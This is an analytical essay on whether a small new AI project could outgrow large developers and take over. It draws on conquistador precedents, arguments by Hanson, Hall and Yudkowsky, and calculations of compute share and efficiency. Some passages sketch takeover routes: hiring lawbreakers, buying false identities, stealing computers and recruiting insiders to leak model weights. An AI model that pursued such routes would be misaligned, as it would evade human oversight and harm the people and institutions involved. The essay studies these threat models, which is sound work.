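In 2008, Hanson treated the rest of the world as a single opponent, billions of times stronger than the new system. Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for his forecasts of AI progress, disputed this picture in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). Some people had told him that a system would need more power than everyone else combined to take over the world. He replied that small groups of Europeans had conquered much larger societies in the sixteenth century with nowhere near that much power.

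Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. He allied with the Aztecs' enemies, above all the city-state of Tlaxcala, and by the final campaign about 98% of his army was native. After the Aztecs' defeat he sent similar armies against their neighbours. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men, just after a civil war had split the empire. Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually had about a thousand European soldiers and often fought alongside local forces.

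The argument works because the rest of the world is divided. If two rival alliances have strengths of 51 and 49, a newcomer with a strength of 3 can decide which of them wins. But if it joined the weaker alliance and won, it would still be far from ruling, because its allies would have 49 of the winning side's 52. To end up in charge, the newcomer would have to keep those allies from uniting against it while it grew.

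Disease is the obvious objection, since smallpox killed a large part of central Mexico's population after arriving in 1520, and an epidemic may have helped to start the Inca civil war. Kokotajlo answers that disease did not help Afonso in Asia. But Afonso also had the most support from home, because Portugal wanted the ports and sent ships, cannon and replacements. Cortés also received more men and horses by sea during his campaign. Expeditions with this kind of support look more like an AI system belonging to a large project than a program in a basement.

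Other expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez marched about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four of them survived. The three famous successes show that such conquests are possible, but not how often they succeed. Kokotajlo wrote that he was no historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. After reading more history, he reported in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that his overall opinion hadn't changed.

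A more important difference for a newcomer is that its rivals already have capable AI systems, whereas the Aztecs had no European advisers, horses or steel. Those rivals can also offer the same potential allies more money and a longer record of paying it. The conquests do make Hanson's ten-billion-fold yardstick look too strict, but they are much weaker evidence that a newcomer could outgrow a competitor with the same tools.

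### The people large projects already have

OpenAI has about 1.2 billion weekly users, nearly three times the World Bank's higher estimate of the number of online gig workers. If it asked its users to volunteer for a task and one in ten thousand agreed, it would have 120,000 people. A newcomer would have to recruit 15% of the people with profiles on RentAHuman to get that many there.

Users also come to OpenAI on their own, often several times a week, so the company doesn't have to find people to talk to. They tell it which answers were useful, and it can use this feedback to improve its models. But users can leave for a competitor, and a company that manipulated them would risk lawsuits and the loss of its main source of income.

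Large projects already have staff, contractors and suppliers for work that needs skill or trust. Google, for example, employs people who know how to build a data centre, and Broadcom supplies it with chips under contract. Google can also hire from the same websites as a newcomer. A newcomer may gain a great deal from its first director, bank account and technician, because it can do so little without them, but every large project had these from the start.

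A newcomer might gain more from people whom large projects can't or won't use. It could hire workers willing to break the law, since a newcomer without assets has as little to lose from buying false identities as from stealing computers. It could also recruit an employee of a large project to copy that project's best model, which no number of gig workers could supply. The newcomer has no comparable secret for its rivals to take. Whether an AI could recruit such an employee is unknown. The donation study asked people to give at most a pound, while an engineer who leaked a model would risk a career and possibly prison.

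## Are existing companies and institutions already too strong for a newcomer?

Existing companies are almost certainly too strong for a newcomer that tries to build everything itself, but one that buys and sells like any other company has better prospects. OpenAI started in 2015, long after Google, and by the end of 2025 it had about as much computing power as Google DeepMind. But it relied on billions of dollars from investors and on rented data centres.

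### Hall's accountant

In Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3*, an essay from 2009, J. Storrs Hall argued that an AI working alone would fall steadily behind the market. He began by estimating how much one researcher contributes to AI. About 1% of Americans were scientists or engineers, and he guessed that 1% of those worked on subjects close to AI, which makes 30,000 people. He assumed that together they improved AI as fast as Moore's law improved chips. His figures imply a rate of 0.6 a year, compounded continuously instead of once a year, which adds up to growth of about 82% a year (e^0.6 ≈ 1.82). Each researcher then contributed:

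0.6 ÷ 30,000 = 0.00002, or 0.002% a year

An AI as able as one researcher would need about 35,000 years to double its ability if it worked only on itself. If it instead worked as an accountant and spent its salary on hardware, it would benefit from everyone else's research. At Hall's rate, the computing power that salary buys would double every 14 months.

The AI should stop trading only when it can improve itself as fast as the market improves what it sells. Hall expected the market to speed up too, because other AIs would be working in it. An AI might get better at making chips, but so would Intel, and buying from Intel would still be better. Hall thought this would hold even if the same progress took only a hundredth as many researchers. An AI working alone would then improve by 0.2% a year, far below the market's 82%.

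He also worked out the fastest growth he thought possible. In this scenario, 30,000 AIs of equal ability replace all 30,000 researchers, whose salaries go towards renting servers for the AIs. Hardware gets cheaper at the rate of Moore's law, and the AIs improve their own software equally fast, so their combined ability grows about 3.3-fold a year. After ten years, they can do the work of 5 billion people.

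Hall called this an upper bound, but OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, even without counting improvements in software. His limit was too low because he kept the researchers' budget fixed, whereas investors have enormously increased developers' budgets. His advice to trade looks better, since OpenAI rents almost all its chips.

The accountant example also depends on starting with a single AI of ordinary human ability. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, argues that unlimited improvement would take a community of AIs as able as research scientists, because a single thinker can get stuck in its habits. A community has room for mavericks such as Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift against the accepted view in his field.

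Such a community might not need much hardware. Hall guessed that mature, highly optimised software could match a human with 10 to 100 trillion operations per second. One H100 could then run 20 to 200 human equivalents, and all 30,000 would fit on 150 to 1,500 H100s, which rent for about $4 million to $36 million a year. No known software does a researcher's whole job that cheaply, but a newcomer that wrote such software could afford Hall's community almost at once.

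### Many skills and many people

In a later post that Tomasik quotes, Robin Hanson recalled that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw the choice of architecture (a system's overall design) make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. He argued that to learn much better than its rivals, a small project would have to be much better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning.

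Suppose a system's ability is the average of 200 skills, and a small team makes it ten times as good at five of them:

(195 × 1 + 5 × 10) ÷ 200 = 1.225

The system improves by 22.5% overall. A rival that gets 25% better at every skill would still be slightly ahead.

Anders Sandberg, a researcher on future technologies, concluded that a very small group won't have experts in all the areas a project needs, because people have to specialise as knowledge grows. The group could hire the missing experts, but it would then no longer be very small.

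Hanson also expected projects that share tools to beat isolated ones. New technologies usually start in many incompatible versions, as cars did when some ran on steam, and converge as people find out what works. In his published debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson said that anyone who keeps an odd standard after that tends to lose out, because other people's improvements don't fit. He admired Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand so that each new AI wouldn't have to start from nothing. A comment in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Hanson's summary of Lenat's lesson, that "architecture is overrated" and AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little.

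This view has a mixed record. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right mathematical design could produce human-level intelligence, yet today's language models owe most of their ability to large amounts of text and a fairly simple design. He was right that an AI would have to inherit a great deal of human knowledge. But much of that knowledge turned out to be text on the internet, and a newcomer can download that text or an open-weight model already trained on it. Established groups therefore don't control the knowledge as they would have controlled a hand-built database.

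IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* argues that because most improvements are small, a large system that combines many of them improves smoothly, and the world economy should improve most smoothly of all. If 10,000 independent parts each improve by an unpredictable amount, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the standard deviation of their average improvement is only 0.3 points (30 ÷ √10,000). In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that science advances in small steps too, judging by how often papers are cited. This is a good reason to doubt that the whole economy will improve suddenly, but a newcomer is only one part of the economy, and single parts sometimes do improve suddenly.

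The philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that self-improvement happens across a whole civilisation rather than within any single mind. Nobody could make a computer alone, because it takes miners, chemists, chip designers and a long record of earlier discoveries. The writer Tim Tyler makes a similar point about companies in *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?* Google has been using people and machines to improve itself since the 1990s, and he sees no particular moment from which to date its takeoff.

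In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding agrees with Hanson that growth is considerably more likely to be spread over many systems than concentrated in one. He also expected growth to be slow, partly because the computing power used in the largest training runs seemed to have stopped rising after 2018. That computing power has since grown about fivefold a year, which is evidence against his view of how fast AI would advance but little evidence about how many projects would advance together.

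### The argument as four premises

Together, these writers' claims make one argument:

1. Improving an AI takes many separate skills and resources, and no single insight can replace most of them.
2. A small project can't supply most of them itself.
3. Existing companies and markets combine the work of millions of people well enough to improve faster than a small project can.
4. Whatever a newcomer can buy from them, its rivals can buy too.

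Conclusion: a newcomer can't outgrow its rivals.

Yudkowsky denied premise 1. He pointed out that human brains have only about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains and a very similar design, yet humans are far more capable. A few changes to the brain may therefore have improved almost every skill at once. In the example with 200 skills, a tenfold improvement in learning itself would eventually raise all 200.

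Language models partly support him. The same model can write code, translate and explain a contract, and larger models are usually better at all three. But to build larger models, developers had to spend more on chips and make many engineering improvements. The evidence for a general learning ability is therefore much stronger than the evidence that a small team could find a cheap way to improve it tenfold.

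### What organisations waste

Another reply denies premise 3, because organisations waste much of their members' ability. Suppose everyone in a group has to keep in touch with everyone else, and each colleague takes up 2% of a person's working time. In a group of *n* people, each has 1 − 0.02(*n* − 1) of the week left for other work:

| Group size | Time left per person | Total work, in full-time people |
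|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 8.2 |
| 25 | 52% | 13 |
| 50 | 2% | 1 |

Companies avoid this by setting up departments, so that most people deal with only a few others. But information then has to pass through layers of managers. If each layer passes on 90% of what matters, only 59% gets through five layers.

Employees also have their own interests, and a manager may hide a failing project to protect a bonus. Hanson argued that economists understand quite well how selfish creatures can cooperate. Such creatures might have to spend somewhat more on policing, he said, but a global economy could survive that. Yudkowsky replied that an AI would suffer much less from such problems than selfish humans, because it could monitor all its investments at once and inspect its advisers' source code. Hanson also thought AIs might buy and sell parts of minds, and in such a market an established company could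 buy the same improvements as a newcomer.

Current AI systems don't fit Yudkowsky's description well. The important part of a modern model is billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably read its intentions from them. Current systems also have trouble keeping track of tasks. Some of Andon Labs' agents failed at running a simulated vending machine because they lost track of a delivery.

Human groups have also had a long time to develop ways of working together. In *What Makes Us Smart*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue that cultural evolution can turn "mindless mobs into wise crowds" through political, legal and scientific institutions. A newcomer running a thousand copies of a model would need its own rules for deciding which copy is right. It could take many of these rules from human institutions, since anyone can read how a court or a scientific journal works.

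### Kasparov against the World

Adding people to an organisation increases the amount of work it can do, but raises the ability of its best thinker only slightly. Suppose we score ability like IQ, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The best of 100 randomly chosen people would score about 138, the best of 10,000 about 158, and the best of a million about 173, so each hundredfold increase adds fewer points than the one before.

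In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways a system could far surpass humans. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds so well that it vastly outperforms any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Companies have collective intelligence, but none comes close to Bostrom's standard for superintelligence.

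A chess game in 1999 matched a large group against one exceptional player. Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played White against "the World", more than 50,000 people who voted over the internet on Black's moves. Four young chess players recommended moves, and the participants discussed them on a public forum. One of the four, 15-year-old Irina Krush, organised much of the World's analysis. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

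Kasparov and the World team both had plenty of time for each move, so speed mattered little. The World had vastly more people and still lost, which suggests that numbers can't fully make up for a lack of skill. But most of the voters would have lost quickly to Kasparov on their own, and together they gave him one of his hardest games. Krush and others collected and checked the crowd's ideas, which probably helped more than the vote did.

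The contest wasn't entirely even. Kasparov moved first and could read his opponents' discussion. Late in the game, a delay kept Krush's recommendation from reaching the voters in time, and they chose a weaker move.

Chess also favours the best single thinker, because one mistake can lose the game and the work of choosing a move is hard to divide among many people. But Kasparov could not have built a chip factory alone, however long he had. A newcomer whose advantage is the quality of its thinking would do best at work that resembles chess, such as finding a flaw in a program or designing an algorithm.

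If the game were played today, the World would probably win. Chess programs on ordinary phones can now beat any human, so the voters would only have to choose the program's move. An organisation can make up for its members' limits by adopting a better tool, if it can get the tool and will follow its advice.

### Copies and speed

Sandberg's point about specialists, which supports premise 2, holds for humans because each specialist takes decades to train. Hall argued that the first AI scientist would just add one more scientist to the field. Tyler replied that people could clone it once it matured, which might have a much greater effect.

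Speed would also help. Hall calculated that if hardware kept improving, then ten years after the first human-level AI, the same program would run 1,000 times as fast on a machine of the same price. It could take a college course in ten minutes and do a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. A small project could then train its own specialists instead of hiring them.

But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a majority vote among three copies helps much less than a vote among three independent workers. Hall's worry about the lone thinker applies here too. A market with models from several developers has more variety.

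Large projects can also copy their AI systems. With 1.74 million H100e, OpenAI could run over 200,000 times as many copies of a given model as a newcomer with 8 H100e. A newcomer could therefore still be far behind even if copying solved its shortage of experts.

### Trade as a way to grow

Premise 4 is mostly true of hardware, which anyone with enough money can rent. Tyler also doubted that a new AI would find large unused resources. People were already linking computers into networks to factor large numbers or send spam, and scientists were already re-analysing each other's data.

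Yet a newcomer that follows Hall's advice can grow. The accountant starts with no chips, sells something it is good at, and uses the money to buy chips from people who make them better than it could. Hall thought an AI could reinvest perhaps 10% of its resources in improving itself. Tyler answered that a small share of a large income can still pay for a lot of research. For example, an AI business that earned $20 billion a year could spend $2 billion on research.

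Trade could also help a newcomer spread. Tomasik suggested that a good way for an AI to spread would be to become a useful program that many people want to install. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of part of Bostrom's book, notes that a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying hardware, and that the new abilities of human-level AI would attract investment.

Existing companies often help a newcomer that they might have stopped by acting together, because each can profit from helping. For example, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 without any data centres of their own. Amazon and Google invested in it and rented it chips, and by the end of 2025 it was using computing power equivalent to about 1.2 million Nvidia H100 chips. Google makes money from Anthropic's growth even though Google's own models compete with Anthropic's.

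This case shows that incumbents can lose their lead to a newer company. It is weaker evidence that a program in a basement could overtake them, because Anthropic's founders were well-known researchers who could raise large sums and already knew how to build a leading model.

To outgrow its rivals, a newcomer needs something they can't buy, such as a better method that it keeps secret. Selling a service makes that advantage harder to keep, because customers can see what the newcomer's AI can do, and competitors can buy its answers and train their own models on them.

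A newcomer that trades also depends on its suppliers. Tyler imagined regulators forbidding a powerful AI from sharing technology with Intel. If Intel then progressed too slowly, the AI might develop its own chips and overtake it. That would be very hard for a newcomer today, since an advanced chip factory costs more than $10 billion and takes years to build.

### How quickly companies adopt AI

Existing companies can stay ahead only if they use better AI when it becomes available. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people that the consulting firm McKinsey conducted in May and June. Among organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% had moved AI agents beyond trials in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the figure stayed at 22%.

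The effects on profit have been slower to appear. Although 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as the year before. Only about 6% credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and called its effect significant, a share that was also unchanged. Around a fifth said AI's running costs limited how much they used it.

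Coordination may explain much of this gap. An employee who writes a report in half the time may still wait a week for someone to approve it. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the most successful organisations redesign their work around AI instead of adding it to existing routines, which is harder than buying an AI subscription.

The survey is only a rough guide. Respondents judged their own productivity, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI. The 37% includes organisations with any gain, however small, so that figure could stay flat while their gains grew.

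If the share of large organisations scaling agents keeps rising by 13 percentage points a year, all of them will be doing so in a little under five years. A newcomer whose computing power grew by 50% a month would need only two and a half years to go from 8 H100e to what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, so on these figures the newcomer looks much faster.

But it could keep growing at that rate only if it found customers, and many of them would be these slow companies. A bank that takes a year to approve software from Microsoft is unlikely to let an unknown AI system handle its accounts. Some companies may not need the newcomer's products. In the survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build it with AI coding tools. The newcomer might do better to sell to consumers and young companies, or to start businesses that compete with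 the slow ones.

Slow adoption also gives a newcomer little advantage over OpenAI or Anthropic, because its closest competitors are among the fastest adopters. They can use a new model internally before they sell it, and their programmers don't have to wait for another company's purchasing department. The companies that adopt AI slowly are mostly the newcomer's possible customers.

### Laws and other controls

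Laws could favour large developers. In 2008, Hanson proposed that AI developers be required to show that they could pay for any harm their systems cause, perhaps through insurance. A company with billions of dollars could meet this requirement, but a newcomer with no assets or track record would struggle to find an insurer.

Governments may react too slowly, though. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that an intelligence explosion would force the world to deal with major problems much faster than human institutions are designed to. If a law takes two years to pass, a newcomer growing by 50% a month would go from 8 H100e of computing power to roughly 135,000 in that time.

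Private companies can act much sooner. A cloud provider can close an account within hours, and a bank can freeze a payment the same day. A small newcomer is especially vulnerable because it may have only one cloud provider and one bank.

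## Why would a small project gain more from the internet than a large one?

The same number of extra chips can multiply a newcomer's computing power but add less than 1 per cent to a large project's. The idea that the internet favours small projects is based on this difference.

### The argument about initial size

*I know when the Singularity will occur*, the half-joking LessWrong post about Google, makes the argument in most detail. Without the jokes, it has five steps:

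1. An AI system can become more capable by getting more hardware or by finding better algorithms.
2. Its designers will have made its algorithms as efficient as they could, so to improve on their work it would have to be smarter than they are.
3. The first human-level AI won't be that smart. Developers will fail many times before they succeed, and the first success will be only slightly better than the last failure.
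4. The AI therefore has to grow by adding hardware first. It can redesign itself once the extra hardware has made it smarter.
5. Developers will build the AI as soon as they have just enough hardware to run it. An AI written for a desktop computer can find a million times as much hardware elsewhere, but one written for all of Google's data centres can't.

The author thought a fast takeoff would most likely start with an AI about as smart as a chimpanzee. This AI would get orders of magnitude more hardware, become smarter by brute force, and only then rewrite its own code. An AI that already uses all of Google's machines can't take this path, so it would need superhuman intelligence before it could start to improve itself.

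Step 2 is too strict, because an AI can improve on its designers' work without being smarter than they are. If the designers have 500 promising ideas and time to test 50, an AI of ordinary ability could test the other 450. But testing ideas about AI takes a lot of computing power, so this approach would help a large project more than a newcomer.

Step 5 describes Google better now than it did then. The author guessed that Google might own less than 1% of the world's computing power, and that an AI built for Google would need 1% to 10% of it. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Google now holds roughly 25% of the world's AI computing power. An AI that already used all of Google's chips could increase its computing power only about fourfold, even if it obtained every other AI chip in the world.

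### The example in numbers

At the end of 2025, OpenAI's headroom was about 9, against 2 million for a newcomer with 8 H100e.

Neither could have obtained everything. Suppose each could add 1% of the 16 million H100e in operation, or 160,000:

| | Newcomer | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 8 H100e | 1.74 million H100e |
| After | 160,008 H100e | 1.90 million H100e |
| Growth | 20,000-fold | 9% |

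Even after growing this much, the newcomer has less than a tenth of OpenAI's computing power. To match OpenAI's results, it would need an efficiency advantage, the number of times less computing power one project needs than another for the same result. That advantage would have to be 10.9 (1.743 million ÷ 160,008) if OpenAI didn't grow at all, or 11.9 if OpenAI also added 160,000 H100e.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a range for OpenAI's computing power that would put the 10.9 between about 8 and 14.

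In May, Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's computing power would grow about fourfold during 2026 and the world's about threefold. OpenAI would then end the year with 7 million H100e out of 48 million, and 1% of the total would be 480,000. That would be a 60,000-fold gain for the newcomer, three times its possible gain a year earlier, and a 7% gain for OpenAI. But the newcomer would need a larger efficiency advantage than a year earlier to draw level with an OpenAI that stood still. It would need an advantage of 14.5, or about 17 if the world's computing power grows only 2.6-fold, as Epoch's later figures suggest.

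### The general formula

Let *N* be the newcomer's computing power at the start, *L* the large project's, and *W* the world's. The newcomer obtains a share *a* of the world's total, and the large project obtains a further share *b*. Then:

newcomer's growth = (*N* + *aW*) ÷ *N*

efficiency advantage needed = (*L* + *bW*) ÷ (*N* + *aW*)

When *N* is tiny and the large project gains nothing, the second line reduces to:

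efficiency advantage needed ≈ (*L* ÷ *W*) ÷ *a*

This is the share the large project holds divided by the share the newcomer obtains, or 10.9% ÷ 1% in the example. *N* no longer appears. A newcomer that started with one chip would grow 160,000-fold instead of 20,000-fold, but only because it started from less, and it would end up in almost exactly the same position.

The share obtained matters far more. The costs below again assume a rent of $2.74 per H100e-hour.

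| Share of the world's chips | H100e | Rent per year | Efficiency advantage needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,600 | $38 million | about 1,100 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | $380 million | 109 |
| 1% | 160,000 | $3.8 billion | 10.9 |
| 10.9% | 1.74 million | $42 billion | 1 |

Even 1% of the world's AI computing power is a lot for a newcomer to obtain. Five American companies own 71% of the total, so if they all refused to deal with the newcomer, it would need over 3% of the rest.

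By the same formula, a newcomer gains nothing when its rivals run out of headroom. In an example from Epoch AI, the two leading developers together start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs every year while the world's total triples. Within five years they have about 80%. They have little headroom left by then, but only because they hold the chips that the newcomer wanted. To match a single developer with 40% of the total, a newcomer with 1% would need to be 40 times as efficient.

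### What the internet changes

In the LessWrong post, the small AI and the large one start with the same ability. If a newcomer can do with 8 H100e what OpenAI does with 1.74 million, it is already about 218,000 times as efficient, and a ninth chip would put it ahead. The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that the two start with equal ability.

A weaker version of the argument doesn't require equal ability. Without the internet, the newcomer has to be 218,000 times as efficient as OpenAI to match it. With 1% of the world's chips, or 160,000 H100e, it has to be 11 times as efficient. If its methods are 100 times as efficient as OpenAI's, its first 8 H100e are worth 800 of OpenAI's, which leaves it some 2,000 times behind. With 160,000, it has the equivalent of 16 million and is nine times ahead. Access to other people's hardware could therefore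 decide the outcome for a team with a real breakthrough and no money, but not for one with ordinary methods.

### Large projects can outgrow today's chips

OpenAI could grow more than ninefold even with a headroom of 9, because chip makers keep producing more chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. By then, most of it was in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which weren't on sale at the end of 2023. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI told investors it expected to go from 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power to 30 by 2030. That is a 16-fold increase, and computing power would grow by more than that because newer chips do more computation per watt.

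This growth is slow by a newcomer's standards. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and that its customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply. A newcomer might be able to go from 8 chips to 80 within a day, but Anthropic probably couldn't increase its whole fleet tenfold in a year at any price.

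Anthropic is also bidding for the chips a newcomer would want. It spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, against $2.33 billion a year earlier. Its revenue per dollar of computing rose from $0.40 to $2.08 in little more than a year, so it may outbid everyone even if it gains only a few per cent from each purchase.

### More copies

The LessWrong argument assumes that extra hardware makes an AI smarter. How far this is true depends on whether the AI uses the hardware to run more copies of itself, reason for longer, or train a better model.

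By running more copies of itself, an AI system can increase the work it does almost in proportion to its hardware. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could have generated between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, using a model similar to Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model. The range is wide because long requests take much more computation than short ones. One per cent of those chips could generate 5 million to 200 million tokens a second, enough for 100,000 to 4 million copies at 50 tokens a second each. Eight H100 equivalents could run only about 5 to 200 copies at that speed.

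If a program can recognise a correct answer, a large number of attempts can solve problems that a few would not, even though no single copy is any smarter than before. In 2024, Bradley Brown and colleagues had an open-weight model attempt a set of real programming problems. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt at each, and produced at least one correct answer for 56% with 250 attempts at each. On problems with no automatic check, choosing the best answer became the bottleneck, and the gains levelled off after several hundred attempts.

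Consider a problem that one attempt in 100,000 solves. Five attempts have a 0.005% chance of finding the solution, and 100,000 attempts have a 63% chance:

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

So with the extra hardware, the newcomer would probably solve a problem it otherwise had almost no chance of solving. OpenAI, with about 11 times as many attempts, would be almost certain to solve it in the same time. On easier problems, both would succeed and the difference in hardware wouldn't matter.

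### Longer reasoning

A model can often answer a hard question better if it writes out more intermediate steps first. OpenAI showed this in 2024 with its model o1, whose score on a difficult mathematics exam rose with the computation allowed per question. But each further gain of the same size took several times as much computation as the last.

Small teams can use this too. In 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues used only 1,000 examples to train a 32-billion-parameter model to reason. They then made it reason for longer by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to finish. Its score on the same kind of exam rose from 50% to 57% and then levelled off, and extending the reasoning further sometimes made the model repeat itself in a loop.

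Extra chips help less with longer reasoning than with running more copies, because a model writes its reasoning one token after another. At 100 tokens a second, a million tokens of reasoning takes almost three hours. A newcomer with 20,000 times as many chips can't use them to write a chain 20,000 times as long, since that would take over six years at the same speed. It can follow many lines of reasoning at once and combine the results, but that is closer to running more copies and makes it just as hard to choose the best answer.

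### A larger training run

Training a larger model on more text raises the ability of every copy, so it comes closest to what the LessWrong author meant by getting smarter. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a formula for how a language model's error in predicting text depends on its number of parameters *P* and the number of training tokens *T*:

error = 1.69 + 406 ÷ *P*⁰·³⁴ + 411 ÷ *T*⁰·²⁸

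The 1.69 is the error that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink slowly as the model and its training text grow. Since training takes about six operations per parameter per token, a project with 20,000 times as much computing power can multiply both *P* and *T* by about 141. The model-size term then falls to 19% of its old value and the text term to 25%. OpenAI's extra 9% of computing power would reduce each of its two terms by just over 1%.

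After both have grown, each term is still 40 to 50% higher for the newcomer than for OpenAI, if each uses all its computing power for one training run. This calculation extends the formula far beyond the models Hoffmann and colleagues tested, the largest of which had about 16 billion parameters. Other researchers later corrected the formula's constants, but the corrections don't change the comparison much. It is also unclear how much a given fall in error improves a model's abilities.

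The newcomer's chips would also have to be close together. By a rough estimate for low-communication methods, training might take six times as much computation if the chips were spread across 10,000 sites. The 160,000 H100e would then do the work of about 27,000, and the newcomer would need about a 65-fold efficiency advantage instead of an 11-fold one.

A newcomer could narrow the gap by using all of its computing power for one training run. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to serve customers, and most of its research computing in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs. If OpenAI used a tenth of its fleet for its largest run, that run would have 174,000 H100e, which a newcomer could almost match with all of its 160,000.

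But developers use those experiments to find out what to train. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could repeat the training of GPT-4 23 times a month. GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model in 2023. A project with that capacity can test many designs at a realistic size and keep the best. A newcomer that puts all its computing power into one run has to guess the right design the first time or copy someone else's.

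Because returns diminish in all these ways, doublings may be a better measure of progress than total chips. OpenAI starts 17.7 doublings ahead of the newcomer. Obtaining 1% of the world's chips gives the newcomer 14.3 doublings and leaves it 3.4 behind. If every doubling added the same amount of ability, the newcomer would have closed four-fifths of the gap and would be a far more serious competitor than its share of the hardware suggests.

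### Objections from the original discussion

One reader of *I know when the Singularity will occur*, who wrote software at Google, objected that if a small AI could take off after seizing a large share of the world's hardware, an AI that started with such a share should take off even faster. The author replied that the comparison was between two systems of equal ability, so the small one must be much better designed and will pull ahead once it has the same hardware.

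That reply is correct for systems of equal ability, but today's large projects use their hardware to build systems more capable than any a basement project could run. The objection therefore accurately describes the present industry, even though it doesn't address the author's point.

The same reader suggested that a large AI could search for the small, efficient design itself, with enormous computing power and help from Google's researchers. The author answered that the first large AI would be only about as smart as a human, and so no better at the search than its designers. Even if it succeeded, it would be "in exactly the same starting position as the small AI". The author conceded that this might make a takeoff happen sooner, but thought someone would have more warning of it.

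Google would still own its data centres, so the claim about the starting position is wrong. As the reader already pointed out, an AI with huge resources takes off by using less of them while keeping control of the rest. If a new design needs a tenth of the chips, the other nine-tenths can run more of it. For OpenAI, a tenfold improvement in efficiency would be equivalent to having the computing power of 17.4 million H100s, more than that of all the chips in operation at the end of 2025.

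A search also depends on more than how smart the searcher is. A large project can run many thousands of copies of its best model, day and night, and test their ideas on its own chips. This doesn't guarantee that it will find the efficient design first, but the author gave no good reason to expect that it won't.

The reader added that scaling up and getting more servers are also hard. The author replied that every large website routinely scales up with well-known methods, while finding a fundamentally faster algorithm for a problem happens every ten years or so and is important enough to publish.

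This reply holds for running more copies of an AI system, because the copies can work separately, much as a website serves separate visitors. It fails for training across scattered machines, which nobody could do at a useful scale when the author wrote the reply. The reply also sets too high a standard for efficiency. A developer that halves the number of chips a model needs doubles what its hardware can do, even without finding a fundamentally faster algorithm.

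The reader who worked at Google also objected to the idea of the company running its AI on spare machines at night. There was plenty for the servers to process in quiet hours, such as logs to analyse, the reader said, and an AI team would have a large allocation of its own. The author said the estimate of "one or two orders of magnitude" already allowed for this.

The point about allocations raises a bigger problem for step 5, because a new AI in a large company can also start small. If OpenAI's researchers test a new design on 1,000 H100e and it works far better than expected, the company controls another 1.74 million. The design therefore has a headroom of over 1,700 before anyone rents outside chips. Moving the chips would disappoint some customers, but it wouldn't require a supplier, a loan or stolen passwords. The LessWrong argument compares a newcomer with a large project that has already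 committed all its chips to one system, but large projects mostly split their chips between customers, experiments and final runs.

Another reader thought that the algorithm was the hard part and that Google's computers would only speed up a takeoff, perhaps from a month to a day. That difference could decide a race. If a newcomer needs a month to take off, a large project that learns the newcomer's method within the first four weeks could still finish first.

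The last objection came from a reader, who pointed out that Google could be the most likely single winner, as the author believed, and still have only a small chance of winning. In a lottery with a thousand tickets, someone who holds ten while everyone else holds one is the favourite but will lose 99% of the time. The author declined to give a figure for Google, but suggested elsewhere in the discussion that spending on the first human-level AI may follow a power law. If a few projects spend far more than all the others, one of them will probably win, however many lone programmers are trying.

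Computing power is much more concentrated than the tickets in that lottery. If each developer's share of the tickets had matched its share of operating chips, the five largest developers would have held between 38% and 51% of them at the end of 2025. A thousand newcomers, each with the equivalent of 8 H100 chips, would together have held one in two thousand. A newcomer would have had a better chance than that only if its methods were far better than its hardware.

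## Could better methods make up for a lack of computing power?

In principle they could. A newcomer with 1% of the world's AI chips would need to be about eleven times as efficient as OpenAI to match it, and the field has probably improved that much in one or two years. But OpenAI benefits from the same progress, so the newcomer would need an elevenfold advantage in efficiency that OpenAI can't quickly copy.

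### A few insights

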